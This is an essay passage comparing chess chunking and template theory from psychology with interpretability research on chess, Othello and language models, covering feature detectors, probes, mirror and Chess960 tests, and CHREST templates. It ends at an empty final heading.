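In chunking theory, recognising a pattern brings particular moves to mind, so two candidate moves should often come from different patterns. Similarly, LC0's two most likely moves in a position depend mostly on different features. Lin and colleagues took the 100 features that most influenced each move's probability, then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. The average overlap was 7.05%, which corresponds to roughly 13 shared features out of 100. In positions where LC0 strongly preferred one move, it was 1.63%, or about three features. Two random sets would overlap by 0.17%.

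Features also mostly influence later features in the same set. In the confident positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features behind the same move by 67.1% on average, and those behind the rival move by 1.8%.

This is weaker support for chunks than it first appears. LC0 computes each move's score from the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, and in the last layers nearly all the influential features sit on those two squares. Two moves between different squares would therefore depend on different features in almost any storage format. When both moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%. The measure also misses certain general variables. A feature that raised the scores of all moves equally, as material balance could, would leave their probabilities unchanged and so would not count as influential for any of them.

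### A missed mate in one

LC0 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, but Lin and colleagues examined a position in which it did not choose the mate. White's queen on h3 can mate by capturing a pawn on h7, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen and a knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from reaching the square. LC0 gave this move a probability of 28.8%. Its highest-ranked move was capturing on g7 with a pawn (35.8%), and it gave 26.1% to capturing on d7 with the queen.

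Much of the mating pattern was present in the network. The three bishop features were active on h7 and took input from d3. When Lin and colleagues cut that connection, the probability of mate fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. Pushing the three features well below zero, a more drastic change than removing them, lowered it to 0.7%. They also found a Lorsa feature for the squares an opponent's rook defends, which was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity onto h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, the probability of mate dropped to 9.32%.

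White's own pawn on g2 caused the problem, though it has nothing to do with the mate. LC0 gave the mate 91.7% with that pawn off the board, and 90.6% with the pawn in place but the own-pawn feature on g2 ablated. These results rule out the explanation that LC0 lacked the mating pattern.

Lin and colleagues' explanation of the pawn's effect is less convincing. Ablating the pawn feature reduced a later queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%, and that later feature tends to be more active when the player's queen is protected (a correlation of 0.52). They conclude that the pawn made the queen seem safe where it stood, which biased LC0 towards a quieter move. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of mate by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn, so most of the pawn's effect must come through other paths in the network.

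The case fits both answers to the question of format. If a system matches stored configurations, we would expect an irrelevant pawn to change its response to a whole position. But the steps that Lin and colleagues could trace involve nameable properties, such as a bishop's control of a square, a rook's defence and a pawn on g2. A system that adds up many such properties with slightly wrong weights would make the same mistake.

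### Tactical features in Maia-3

Lin and colleagues chose to present features they could interpret. The sample from Maia-3 is fairer. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on the fourth and fifth of the eight layers in an earlier version of Maia-3, and annotated the first 20 features from each. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample of the 8,192. Of the 38 features with a published description, six count as uninterpretable and a seventh as only partly interpretable.

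Many of the remaining features are tactical. One activates on an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, another on a square from which the player's knight could give check, and another on an enemy king at risk of back-rank mate. Others combine two seemingly unrelated things, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". The transcoder may have failed to separate features in superposition, or the two things may share an element that the annotators didn't recognise.

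Only a few descriptions resemble psychologists' chunks. The best candidate is an enemy pawn in the corner that shelters the king and faces one of the player's own pawns. Another is a developing square for the knight in positions from the Queen's Gambit, a common opening. By a rough count, most of the others describe how one or two pieces relate to a square. A pin, for example, can occur on c6 or f3 and is still a pin regardless of how the other pieces are arranged.

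These descriptions are based on the positions that activate each feature most strongly. Monroe and colleagues did not check them with rules, as Lin and colleagues did, and such a check would probably show lower precision or recall for some of them. They chose these two layers partly because early tests suggested that their representations were the most interpretable. Even so, detectors for tactical relations appear in both Maia-3, which learned to imitate people, and LC0, which learned from its own games.

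### Words and names as single units

Language models receive text in pieces, called tokens, that often mean nothing. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The word's meaning doesn't follow from these tokens, so the model must have stored it somewhere. Feucht and colleagues call the set of such stored units an implicit vocabulary.

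The researchers trained probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to read out the current token and its neighbours. For most tokens, this information stayed readable in the early layers, but on the last token of a name or a long word, it disappeared quickly. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon fail to recover from the activations on "Wars" that the previous token was "Star", or even that the current one is "Wars". The effect appeared in more than 5,000 prompts about known facts and on the last tokens of about 80,000 words from Wikipedia. Plausibly, the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the whole.

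This resembles a chunk in a way the chess features do not. Chase and Simon thought that short-term memory holds a label for the whole while the parts stay elsewhere, and here too a single unit seems to replace the parts. But the probes are linear, so the fragments could remain in a form they can't detect. The model can still use the earlier tokens at their own positions. The result is also only a correlation, since Feucht and colleagues interpret erasure as a sign of a mechanism that forms whole words but did not isolate that mechanism.

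Their attempt to list the vocabulary worked poorly. They scored each sequence of tokens. The score rises if the probes get worse at identifying tokens inside the sequence between layers 1 and 9, and falls if they get worse at identifying tokens outside it. For Llama-2-7b, they found about 1,800 sequences in 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9% were words or names, but the list contained less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names, though others were set phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". Erasure is therefore a tendency that holds on average, and a bad test of whether any particular sequence is a unit.

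Later work shows that a unit for a name can respond to much more than the name's spelling. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active for paraphrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in many languages, and for pictures of the bridge. Its activity is strongest only when the bridge is present, and amplifying it made the model steer conversations back to the bridge. The feature stands for one specific thing but responds to it in many forms, whereas a chess chunk is limited to particular pieces on particular squares.

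### Many partial rules

The best evidence for narrow detectors comes from raw neurons, because their narrowness can't be the result of a dictionary splitting broader features. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. A move is legal if it encloses a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. There are 1,036 such line patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. A compact program would check them all with one general rule.

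Othello-GPT seems to work differently. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, individual neurons in three of its later layers recognise 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Each neuron responds to a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. Other neurons help determine which player owns each disc. One follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule fails when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers correct the error.

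Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four tests on the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then ablated the neurons for one line pattern. Excluding the centre of the board, the probability of a move fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did.

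The tenfold difference shows that the neurons do what the trees describe. The low 7.7% figure shows that something else supports the move in most positions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms and that more than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a short rule. A tree with four tests also can't express a condition on five squares, so the method would miss the larger patterns that most resemble a master's chunks.

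In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to distinguish legal from illegal moves, and to distinguish three kinds of illegal move (playing on an occupied square, enclosing no opposing discs, and moving out of turn). The probes separated them well, so the network carries information about legality in general, not only about particular lines. The network could still be using partial rules, because the legality signal could be their sum, and Cao and colleagues leave the question of causes to future work. They also found that the probability of an illegal move rises through the game to 7.1% near the end, which one would expect from many imperfect rules rather than a correct general one.

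Training data also matters. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Keyon Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model gave different predictions for the same board depending on the moves that had led there, and it produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues think it probably memorised common sequences. Championship games repeat sequences of moves, unlike random games, so the result gives some support to the view that a network is more likely to store patterns it sees often.

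Arithmetic in language models looks similar, even though there is a short general method, taught in school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models on problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, their main example, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. They classified 91% of the most important neurons as simple heuristics. For instance, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. The combined effect of many such neurons makes 158 the most probable answer. The same kind of mechanism already accounted for most of the performance early in training.

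This classification was lenient, since a neuron counted if 60% of its cases matched the heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues also used only problems that the models had solved, with numbers up to about 1,000. Within those limits, the finding shows that storage can be piecemeal without being a table of memorised sums. It also shows that the pieces need not be chunks, since a heuristic such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" describes a broad property that thousands of problems share and anyone can check.

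### Chunks or nameable variables

The test from chunking theory was whether a feature responds to a whole combination and stops responding when one part is missing. Othello-GPT's line detectors come closest to passing it. Each detects a conjunction of several squares and matches its pattern almost perfectly. But these are not familiar patterns in the psychologists' sense, because Othello-GPT learned them from random games, in which no arrangement is traditional, and each is a fragment of the rules that a person can state in one sentence. Each detector is a legible variable, but a person can't easily grasp the full list.

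The same test gave mixed results in the chess network LC0. When Lin and colleagues made h7 look defended, three features that combine several attackers and defenders around the king fell to zero, as a chunk should when a part doesn't fit. Two others, for checks by the queen and for captures with check, fell by only 31.5% and 14.8%. These two respond by degrees, more like a weighted sum of evidence than a branch in a discrimination net.

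The detectors differ from human chunks more clearly in their contents than in their all-or-none behaviour. A master's typical chunk is a fixed arrangement of pieces, such as a castled king or a pawn chain, which may threaten nothing. The detectors in LC0 and Maia-3 mostly pick out relations that bear on the next move, such as pins, checks, captures and defended squares. The difference in tasks may explain this. Psychologists asked players to rebuild positions from memory, and players need fixed arrangements for that. LC0 and Maia-3 receive the position as input and only have to choose a move. If so, part of the mismatch comes from comparing memory with move choice, and the patterns that masters use when they play would be a fairer comparison.

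So far, the evidence supports the prediction of many narrow detectors, but not the prediction that they would be chunks. Most of the detectors researchers have described respond to ordinary conditions that have names, but are narrower than those names suggest. This conclusion is provisional because researchers could describe only what they had words for. Real chunks could still turn up in places like the skewer detector's missing 88.4%. To find them, someone would have to take the positions in which that detector is active, remove one piece at a time, and see which removals make it inactive.

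## Patterns tied to a place and patterns that generalise

LC0's skewer detector was active in only 11.6% of the cases that fit its description, and the cases where it was active may share a part of the board. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether human chunks depend on where the pieces are on the board. The answer affects how many patterns a master has to learn, and whether a general name such as "bishop defended by a pawn" describes something the master has stored.

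### Holding's 2,500 chunks

The usual estimate of 50,000 chunks counts the same pattern separately for each set of squares it appears on. Holding estimated about 2,500, assuming that players recognise a pattern on any squares and in either colour. Holding reckoned that treating White and Black patterns alike would halve the total, so ignoring location would have to cut the remaining 25,000 by a factor of ten. Gobet and Simon point out that the program behind the 50,000 estimate already stored matching White and Black patterns as one chunk, so the halving is a mistake and the dispute is mostly about location.

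On Gobet and Simon's reading, one of Holding's chunks might describe a bishop that attacks a knight from direction *x* while a pawn protects the knight from direction *y*, which would fit many places on the board. They object that moving a pattern changes what it does. On an otherwise empty board, a white bishop on e3 defended by a pawn on d2 controls nine squares. If the bishop is moved to h7 and the pawn to g6, the pawn still defends the bishop, but the bishop controls only one square.

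The example shows that a player must know where a pattern is to judge it. It doesn't show that the location has to be part of the chunk, since a player could recognise a general pattern and register its location separately. Gobet and Simon argue for storing the two together because it is faster, since a player can use a specific chunk as soon as they recognise it but needs extra time to fill in the variables of a general one.

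Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*, give examples in which the result depends on where the pieces stand on the board. Two critics of chunking theory had called one position essentially the same wherever it stood. Lane and Gobet shift its pieces down and to the left, which leaves Black with no legal move and turns a win for White into a draw. They also discuss the smothered mate, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The version they discuss works only in a corner, because it needs the edges of the board to stop the king from escaping.

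But Lane and Gobet concede that storing the location with the pattern rules out a natural generalisation. A player who learns that a pawn on d4 can take a knight on e5 ought to know at once that a pawn on e4 can take a knight on f5. They suggest that small changes to CHREST could restore this generalisation.

### The mirror-image experiment

Gobet and Simon tested the two views by reflecting positions. One reflection swaps the White and Black sides, so a white king on g1 becomes a black king on g8. Another swaps left and right, which moves the white king from g1 to b1. A third does both. All three keep every attack and defence, and none changes the position's value unless a player can still castle. If chunks contained only relations, players should recall the original and its three reflections equally well.

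They first ran the test on a simplified CHREST whose chunks all include location. Averaged over nets of different sizes, it recalled 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions, 63.2% after the colour swap, 53.3% after the left-right swap and 52.5% after both. The left-right swap lowers recall more because it moves most kings to squares where kings seldom stand. In a database of 10,500 games, 82% of white kings and 85% of black kings were on the three right-hand columns after 20 moves.

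Then 25 players, rated from 1680 to 2540, saw similar positions for five seconds each. In the text, Gobet and Simon report the players' scores for pairs of conditions.

| | Normal and colour-swapped | Both left-right versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 |
| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 |
| Class A players (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 |
| Simulation | 64.3% | 52.9% | 11.4 |

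On average the players lost 10.3 percentage points, close to the simulation's 11.4. None of them seemed to notice the change to the positions. Gobet and Simon stress that the loss in percentage points grew with skill, as the simulation had predicted. However, each group lost about the same proportion of its score, roughly a fifth.

The result rules out the extreme version of Holding's view, in which location plays no part, but it is less decisive against milder versions. Players kept about four fifths of their score, but the simulation kept just as much without any general patterns, because many of its location-specific chunks also occur in reflected positions. The players' scores therefore don't establish that they relied mostly on general patterns, and the experiment can't show how much general knowledge they had.

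A left-right swap changes the direction of the relations between pieces as well as their locations. A pawn that defended a bishop from the left now defends it from the right, so a player whose chunks ignored location but recorded direction would also do worse. Gobet and Simon regret that no transformation moves the pieces while keeping both their relations and their orientation.

The evidence on colour is weak. The players' scores for normal and colour-swapped positions did not differ reliably, and even the simulation lost only 2.2 points. Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks include colour as well as location, but the human results support only the claim about location.

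### Swapped and hybrid quarters

Saariluoma's experiments help with the problem of direction because they move the pieces without turning them around. Saariluoma cut a chess position into quarters and swapped two diagonally opposite ones. Gobet and Simon report that players still recalled the unmoved quarters well, but recalled the moved quarters worse than random positions, although the relations within each quarter were intact. When Saariluoma moved all four quarters, recall was close to that for random positions.

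Players might have ignored the moved quarters because they look odd, with white pieces where black ones usually stand. So Saariluoma also built hybrid positions from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its usual place. Players recalled these about as well as real positions, so familiar pieces on familiar squares were enough for good recall. A hybrid has no overall plan or opening behind it, which makes this result hard to explain if masters mainly remember the gist of a position.

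These results are strong evidence that location matters when people recall a position after seeing it for a few seconds. But the task favours that outcome, because the player has to put every piece back on its exact square.

### Grouping positions by what they mean

Linhares and Brum (2007), in *Understanding our understanding of strategic scenarios*, argued that chunks mainly encode the abstract roles that pieces play. They asked players to sort 20 positions into pairs. The positions formed ten pairs that each shared an idea, such as winning material by attacking two pieces at once. Ten of the positions also formed five pairs that looked almost identical but differed in meaning. For example, two endgames had nearly the same arrangement of pieces, but White could win only the first, because the bishops moved on squares of the same colour in the first and of different colours in the second.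 The stronger players paired positions almost entirely by idea, while the weaker ones found only about half of the pairs that shared an idea.

However, the players had been told to look for strategic similarity. Bilalić and Gobet (2009), in *They do what they are told to do*, repeated the task but asked some players to match positions by appearance instead. The experts in this group mostly paired positions that looked alike, so Bilalić and Gobet concluded that the task reveals little about how experts store chess knowledge. In their reply, *How can experts see the invisible?* (2009), Linhares and Brum objected to asking experts to act like novices. They argued that experts can follow either instruction, but novices can't match positions using strategic ideas they don't have.

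León-Villagrá and Jäkel (2013), in *Categorization and Abstract Similarity in Chess*, asked 30 players to pair positions that "intuitively seemed similar", as if thinking of similar positions during a game. The 16 stronger players made an average of 5.5 abstract pairs and 1.7 visual pairs, while the 14 weaker players made 3.1 abstract pairs and 3.4 visual pairs. The players also labelled their pairs. The weaker players gave visual similarity as the reason for 34 of their 140 pairs, and the stronger players for 5 of their 160. When León-Villagrá and Jäkel recounted the pairs using these labels, the gap in abstract pairs widened, with an average of 6.3 for the stronger players and 1.8 for the weaker players.

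Stronger players do use general categories without being explicitly told to, and they can name many of them. This doesn't contradict the recall experiments, because these players had unlimited time and had already evaluated every position and chosen a move, so they may have worked out the categories rather than recognised them. Linhares and Brum's positions also contrasted appearance with meaning so sharply that they may have steered people towards those two options.

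Chess masters probably know both patterns tied to a place and patterns that generalise. Gobet and Simon accept that masters have some general chunks, since masters have concepts such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others. According to *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015), Charness has proposed that skilled players use different representations for different tasks. In template theory, patterns can also generalise through slots whose contents can vary.

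A brain-imaging study also fits this view. In *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, Costantino, Bilalić and Op de Beeck (2025) showed 40 boards to 20 experts and 20 novices. Half the boards contained a checkmate, and each of these had a nearly identical counterpart in which a single pawn prevented the mate. Boards that looked alike produced similar brain activity in both groups, but whether a board contained a checkmate affected the experts' activity more strongly. This shows that experts represent relations that novices barely register, although Costantino and colleagues did not test whether those representations depend on location.

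### Predictions for a network

If a network stores chess patterns in location-specific chunks, it should have separate features for the same relation in different places. A feature for a pawn shield around a king on g1 should be inactive when the same shield stands around a king on b1. A different feature should respond there, if the pattern is common enough for the network to have learned it. The network should also perform worse when pieces stand in unfamiliar places, even if the relations between them are ordinary. If it stores general relations instead, one feature should respond to the shield across the board, and the change of place should barely affect performance.

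This would explain low recall for a named feature. A skewer detector, for example, might respond only to skewers along the back row. Monroe and colleagues report that many of Maia-3's features for forks and pins are most active on the squares involved in the tactic, and that some puzzling features make sense once one sees which squares activate them. To test the prediction, a researcher could count how often each feature is active on each square and compare that with how often the tactic occurs there.

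### Chess with a shuffled starting row

Chess960 is a rougher test. It follows the normal rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings no longer help. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it to study an 18-layer chess transformer with 270 million parameters that had learned to choose moves without search. They trained probes on a standard set of labelled positions to detect six concepts in the network's activations. Players rated above 2200 then labelled 240 new positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept.

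The table gives results for the most accurate of the three kinds of probe, which is trained to find a direction that separates positions with the concept from positions without it. A knight outpost is a secure square for a knight deep in the opponent's territory.

| Concept | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
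| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Every probe did worse on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but their figures show losses of about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. They conclude that the network relies on memorised configurations and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts.

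That goes further than the evidence. A probe trained on standard positions may itself learn shortcuts, such as where knights usually stand when there is an outpost, and these could fail on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts in a general way. Training the probe on Chess960 should remove that problem. Accuracy was then slightly higher for three of the six concepts but fell further for the other three. But with only 40 examples of each concept, a probe might do badly for lack of data.

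Chess960 also removes only some of the familiar patterns. The pawns start on their normal squares, and castling puts the king and rook on the same squares as in ordinary chess, so a middle-game position can still contain an ordinary castled king. Lomasov and colleagues did not test human players, so it's unclear whether masters would also find these concepts harder to spot in Chess960.

Accuracy also depended on the layer. Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. For well-defined concepts, accuracy was around 80–85% in layers 2 and 5, and it typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. For pawn play in the centre, the accuracy of probes trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960 fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. These results give no sign that later layers transfer better, as one might expect if the network first detected patterns in particular places and later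 combined them into general concepts.

But the early accuracy may not reflect much understanding. A network has done little processing by layer 2, so a probe that reaches 80% there may depend mostly on simple facts about which pieces stand where. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with a probe on the raw board, which would have shown how much the network adds. The later decline could mean that the network discards these concepts or that it stores them in a form the probes can't read. Two of the three kinds of probe also read only the activations at the point where the network scores its move, and in later layers those activations may mainly carry information about the choice.

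### Legal moves and good moves

The network also plays worse in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues put its strength at 2750 Elo in standard chess and "closer to amateur level" in Chess960, though they give no Elo figure for Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, report more favourable results. They trained a similar network of the same size on about 525 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. They then tested it on the 959 Chess960 starting positions that differ from the normal one. These included arrangements it had never seen at the start of a game, such as a bishop on a1. It chose a legal move in 96.45% of the positions, although nothing restricted it to legal moves.

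The quality of its moves fell further. It chose Stockfish's top move 56.3% of the time in ordinary test positions and 22.7% of the time in the Chess960 starting positions. This comparison overstates the fall, since many first moves are about equally good. Choosing at random from the 20 or so legal first moves would find the top one about 5% of the time. In full games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search, though the gap was smaller when it played users on Lichess.

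How much performance drops also depends on what is unfamiliar. Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data all positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the last row and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

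This network therefore generalises the rules of movement well and good judgement less well. That partly resembles the human evidence, since players also have general knowledge of chess alongside patterns tied to places. But the network could play legally in new positions with either kind of knowledge. It has seen bishops on nearly every square in some game, so separate knowledge for each square might be enough.

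### What the design already settles

Some networks generalise across colour because of how their designers arranged the input. AlphaZero and LC0 receive the board from the point of view of the player to move. LC0's input for a black king on g8 with Black to move is almost the same as its input for a white king on g1 with White to move, so the same features serve both sides. LC0 also receives an input that indicates which side is to move, which it could use to treat the colours differently (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained instead reads the position as text, with capital letters for White's pieces and small letters for Black's, so it has to learn that the two correspond.

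Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves, learned a similar solution. Early linear probes for black and white discs worked poorly on its activations. Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes work well when they are trained to identify whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players usually alternate, so this coding lets the network use the same rules for legal moves on every turn.

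But Othello-GPT does not generalise across places in the same way. Each of its line detectors works only on particular squares, as the location-specific account predicts. A likely reason is that the network receives each square as an arbitrary label, with no information about which squares are neighbours. Differences in frequency can't explain it, because in random games a line is exactly as common as the line it becomes when the board is rotated 180 degrees.

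LC0's design makes it easier for features to generalise across squares. It applies the same weights to all 64 squares, so a single feature can detect an opponent's knight anywhere on the board, and Lin and colleagues found one that does. Location can still matter, because LC0 also receives a code for each square, marking every other square that some piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board. The code marks 23 squares for a corner square and 35 for a central one. A feature could use this difference to respond only near an edge, which would help it detect a smothered mate.

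LC0's design nearly guarantees a general detector for single pieces, so finding one is weak evidence against location-specific storage. Larger patterns are more informative, because nothing in the design makes LC0 treat a king on g1 and a king on b1 alike, and castling means that its training includes far more positions with the king on g1.

### Running the mirror test on a network

Gobet and Simon's experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher would choose quiet positions in which neither side can still castle, then swap left and right. The best move is mirrored too, so a knight move from f3 to g5 becomes one from c3 to b5. If the network's knowledge doesn't depend on left and right, it should give each move the same probability in its own position. For LC0, the researcher would also have to mirror the seven earlier positions that it receives as input. Swapping the colours would reveal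 almost nothing about LC0, because its input hardly changes, but it would be a useful test for a network that reads positions as text.

The researcher could trace any difference to particular features by comparing each feature's activity on a square with its activity on the mirrored square. A general feature would be about equally active on both. If one feature became inactive and another took its place, the researcher could compare the directions in which they write to see whether later layers receive the same information from both. The researcher would also need to check that the dictionary describes the mirrored positions as accurately as the originals, since its training data contained few positions like the mirrored ones.

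A drop in performance on mirrored positions could be due to the patterns' location or the positions' rarity, because most mirrored positions are unusual. Researchers could control for rarity by training a second network on games in which half the positions are mirrored at random. If that network still had separate features for the two sides of the board, rarity could not be the reason.

Neither Lomasov and colleagues nor Mészáros and colleagues ran this test. Mészáros and colleagues came closest. One of their 959 positions was the exact mirror image of the normal starting position, with the king on d1 and the queen on e1, but they averaged it with the rest in their published scores.

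## Templates: stored patterns with slots to fill

In Charness's experiment, an interfering task reduced players' recall by only 6 to 8%, far less than chunking theory predicts. Gobet adds that recall didn't drop significantly even when the other task was to name the pieces in a different position or find its best move, though players took longer to place the first piece. In another experiment, players saw two positions for eight seconds each and then counted backwards aloud for up to 30 seconds. They were told which position to rebuild only after counting, and they did little worse than players who had seen only one.

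Strong players can also remember several boards at once. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each, then asked them to reconstruct them all. With each extra board, players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces but more pieces in total. Most players can recall at most four or five boards with about 60% accuracy. On boards with 25 pieces, 60% of five boards is 75 pieces, while seven chunks of five pieces hold only 35. After training, one master rebuilt up to nine boards and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly. But this master had learned to link each board to the name of a famous player, so the result is better evidence about memory training than about ordinary chess memory.

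The masters in the multiple-board study also placed up to 15 pieces in quick succession. Researchers usually count pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk. Chase and Simon had found much smaller chunks by the same rule, but their players used a real board. Gobet and Simon point out that a hand holds only about half a dozen pieces, so those players had to pause in the middle of a large chunk to pick up more.

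### Why larger chunks are not enough

Chunking theory could explain these results if masters had chunks of 15 pieces. A player could then keep one label per board, and five labels would cover 75 pieces. Gobet objects that a player would rarely see any particular pattern that large more than once, so they would need an enormous store of patterns to have a match for most positions.

The more pieces a chunk contains, the fewer positions it fits. Suppose that in a certain type of position each piece stands on its usual square 80% of the time, independently of the others. A chunk of five pieces then fits about a third of these positions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a chunk of 15 pieces fits about one in 28 (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). A player would need a separate chunk for every common variation, even though the variations have most of their pieces in common.

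### A core with slots

Template theory keeps the chunks and the discrimination net but adds that some chunks develop into templates. A template has a core, which is a large chunk that stays the same, and slots for whatever varies. A slot can hold a piece, a square, a smaller chunk, a move or a plan, and may have a default value, such as the usual square for a rook in a given opening. Most templates represent familiar opening positions after 10 or 15 moves.

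Gobet and Simon describe a CHREST template whose core has 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. The template also has 13 slots, seven for particular squares and six for particular kinds of piece. On one test position, CHREST filled five of the slots. For example, it put the white king in the slot for g1 and e1 in the slot for a white rook. CHREST could then account for 18 pieces with one template.

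CHREST adds a slot to a chunk if the chunk has at least five elements and more than three of the branches below it in the discrimination net contain the same square, the same kind of piece or the same smaller chunk. The castled king from the earlier example is large enough. If the program has learned four larger chunks that each add a white bishop to it, on e2, e3, f1 and f4, it creates a slot for a white bishop. If four larger chunks put different pieces on e4, it creates a slot for e4. Gobet and Simon chose the threshold of three arbitrarily.

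Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. The program can therefore store new information in long-term memory during a five-second look by filling slots.

Slots also greatly reduce how much a player has to store. A template with four slots and five possible fillers for each can represent 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 complete patterns. Learning each pattern as a separate chunk would take about 83 minutes at eight seconds per chunk. The template needs one core and 20 fillers, which would take less than three minutes at the same rate. The real saving could be larger, since a filler such as "rook on e1" can serve many templates. It could also be smaller, because building a template takes at least several minutes and some of the 625 combinations may never occur in a game.

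With templates, a player needs to hold only one label per board in short-term memory, which would explain why recall survives an interfering task and why it breaks down after four or five boards. In the theory, a player can also learn a new route to a template in about eight seconds, after which remembering the template no longer depends on short-term memory. This fits Gobet and Simon's finding that longer gaps between boards improve recall. It is less clear how players remember one position while they search for the best move in another, since the search should also need short-term memory. Gobet suggests that a template stays active in long-term memory for a while after use, but CHREST did not yet include this when he proposed it.

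### Direct and indirect evidence

Most of the evidence for templates comes from how well the CHREST model fits the data. When Gobet and Simon switched off the slots in their largest simulated master, recall after a ten-second look fell from 84% to 64.5%. Human masters scored between about 85% and more than 96%. Without slots, the program's recall also improved almost not at all when viewing time increased from two to ten seconds. CHREST therefore needs slots to perform like a master, but a different model might not. CHREST may even rely on templates too heavily, since its largest group of pieces averaged 19.6 pieces, compared with 14.5 for human masters.

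The large groups are more direct evidence because researchers measured them in people. But they are evidence for large stored patterns, which don't necessarily have slots.

The closest thing to a direct search for slots is *In Search of Templates*, a study in which Gobet and Jackson trained two students who did not know the rules of chess. Over 15 sessions, the students memorised positions from masters' games. Some belonged to families of similar positions, which Gobet and Jackson chose to encourage templates. CHREST trained on the same positions and formed just over 100 templates for each student. These templates matched about half of the groups of four or more pieces that the students placed in training, and about 30% of those they placed in the five-second tests.

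However, a match required only four shared pieces, and most of the matching pieces came from the cores. For most templates, one student placed none of the pieces that CHREST had predicted for the slots. For the other student, about a quarter of the template pieces were in slots. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for cores than for slots, although both students were beginners and may have had too little practice to form slots.

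Chassy, Lahaye and Gobet (2023), in *Templates But Not Emotions Facilitate the Information Flow*, tested 60 players on sequences of three to five positions. After each sequence, the players saw another position and decided whether it had been in the sequence. Players rated 2000 or above were right 94% of the time and took 3.0 seconds, while weaker players were right 85% of the time and took 3.6 seconds. Chassy and colleagues attribute both advantages to templates. But the new positions came from other games, so players could have rejected them by recognising any large pattern. A test of slots would need new positions that share a core with one of the originals but have different contents in a slot.

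Another objection is that some chess knowledge has no fixed core. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, tested 79 players on chess memory and chess knowledge. Players with more knowledge remembered positions better, even at the same level of experience. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* illustrates the argument with the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several pawns. Two boards can both have a bad bishop without looking alike. The finding is a correlation. Template theory does allow slots for strategic features, but a player would first have to recognise a template with such a slot. "Bad bishop" is also a legible variable, so this objection would favour searching for such variables.

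### What templates predict for networks

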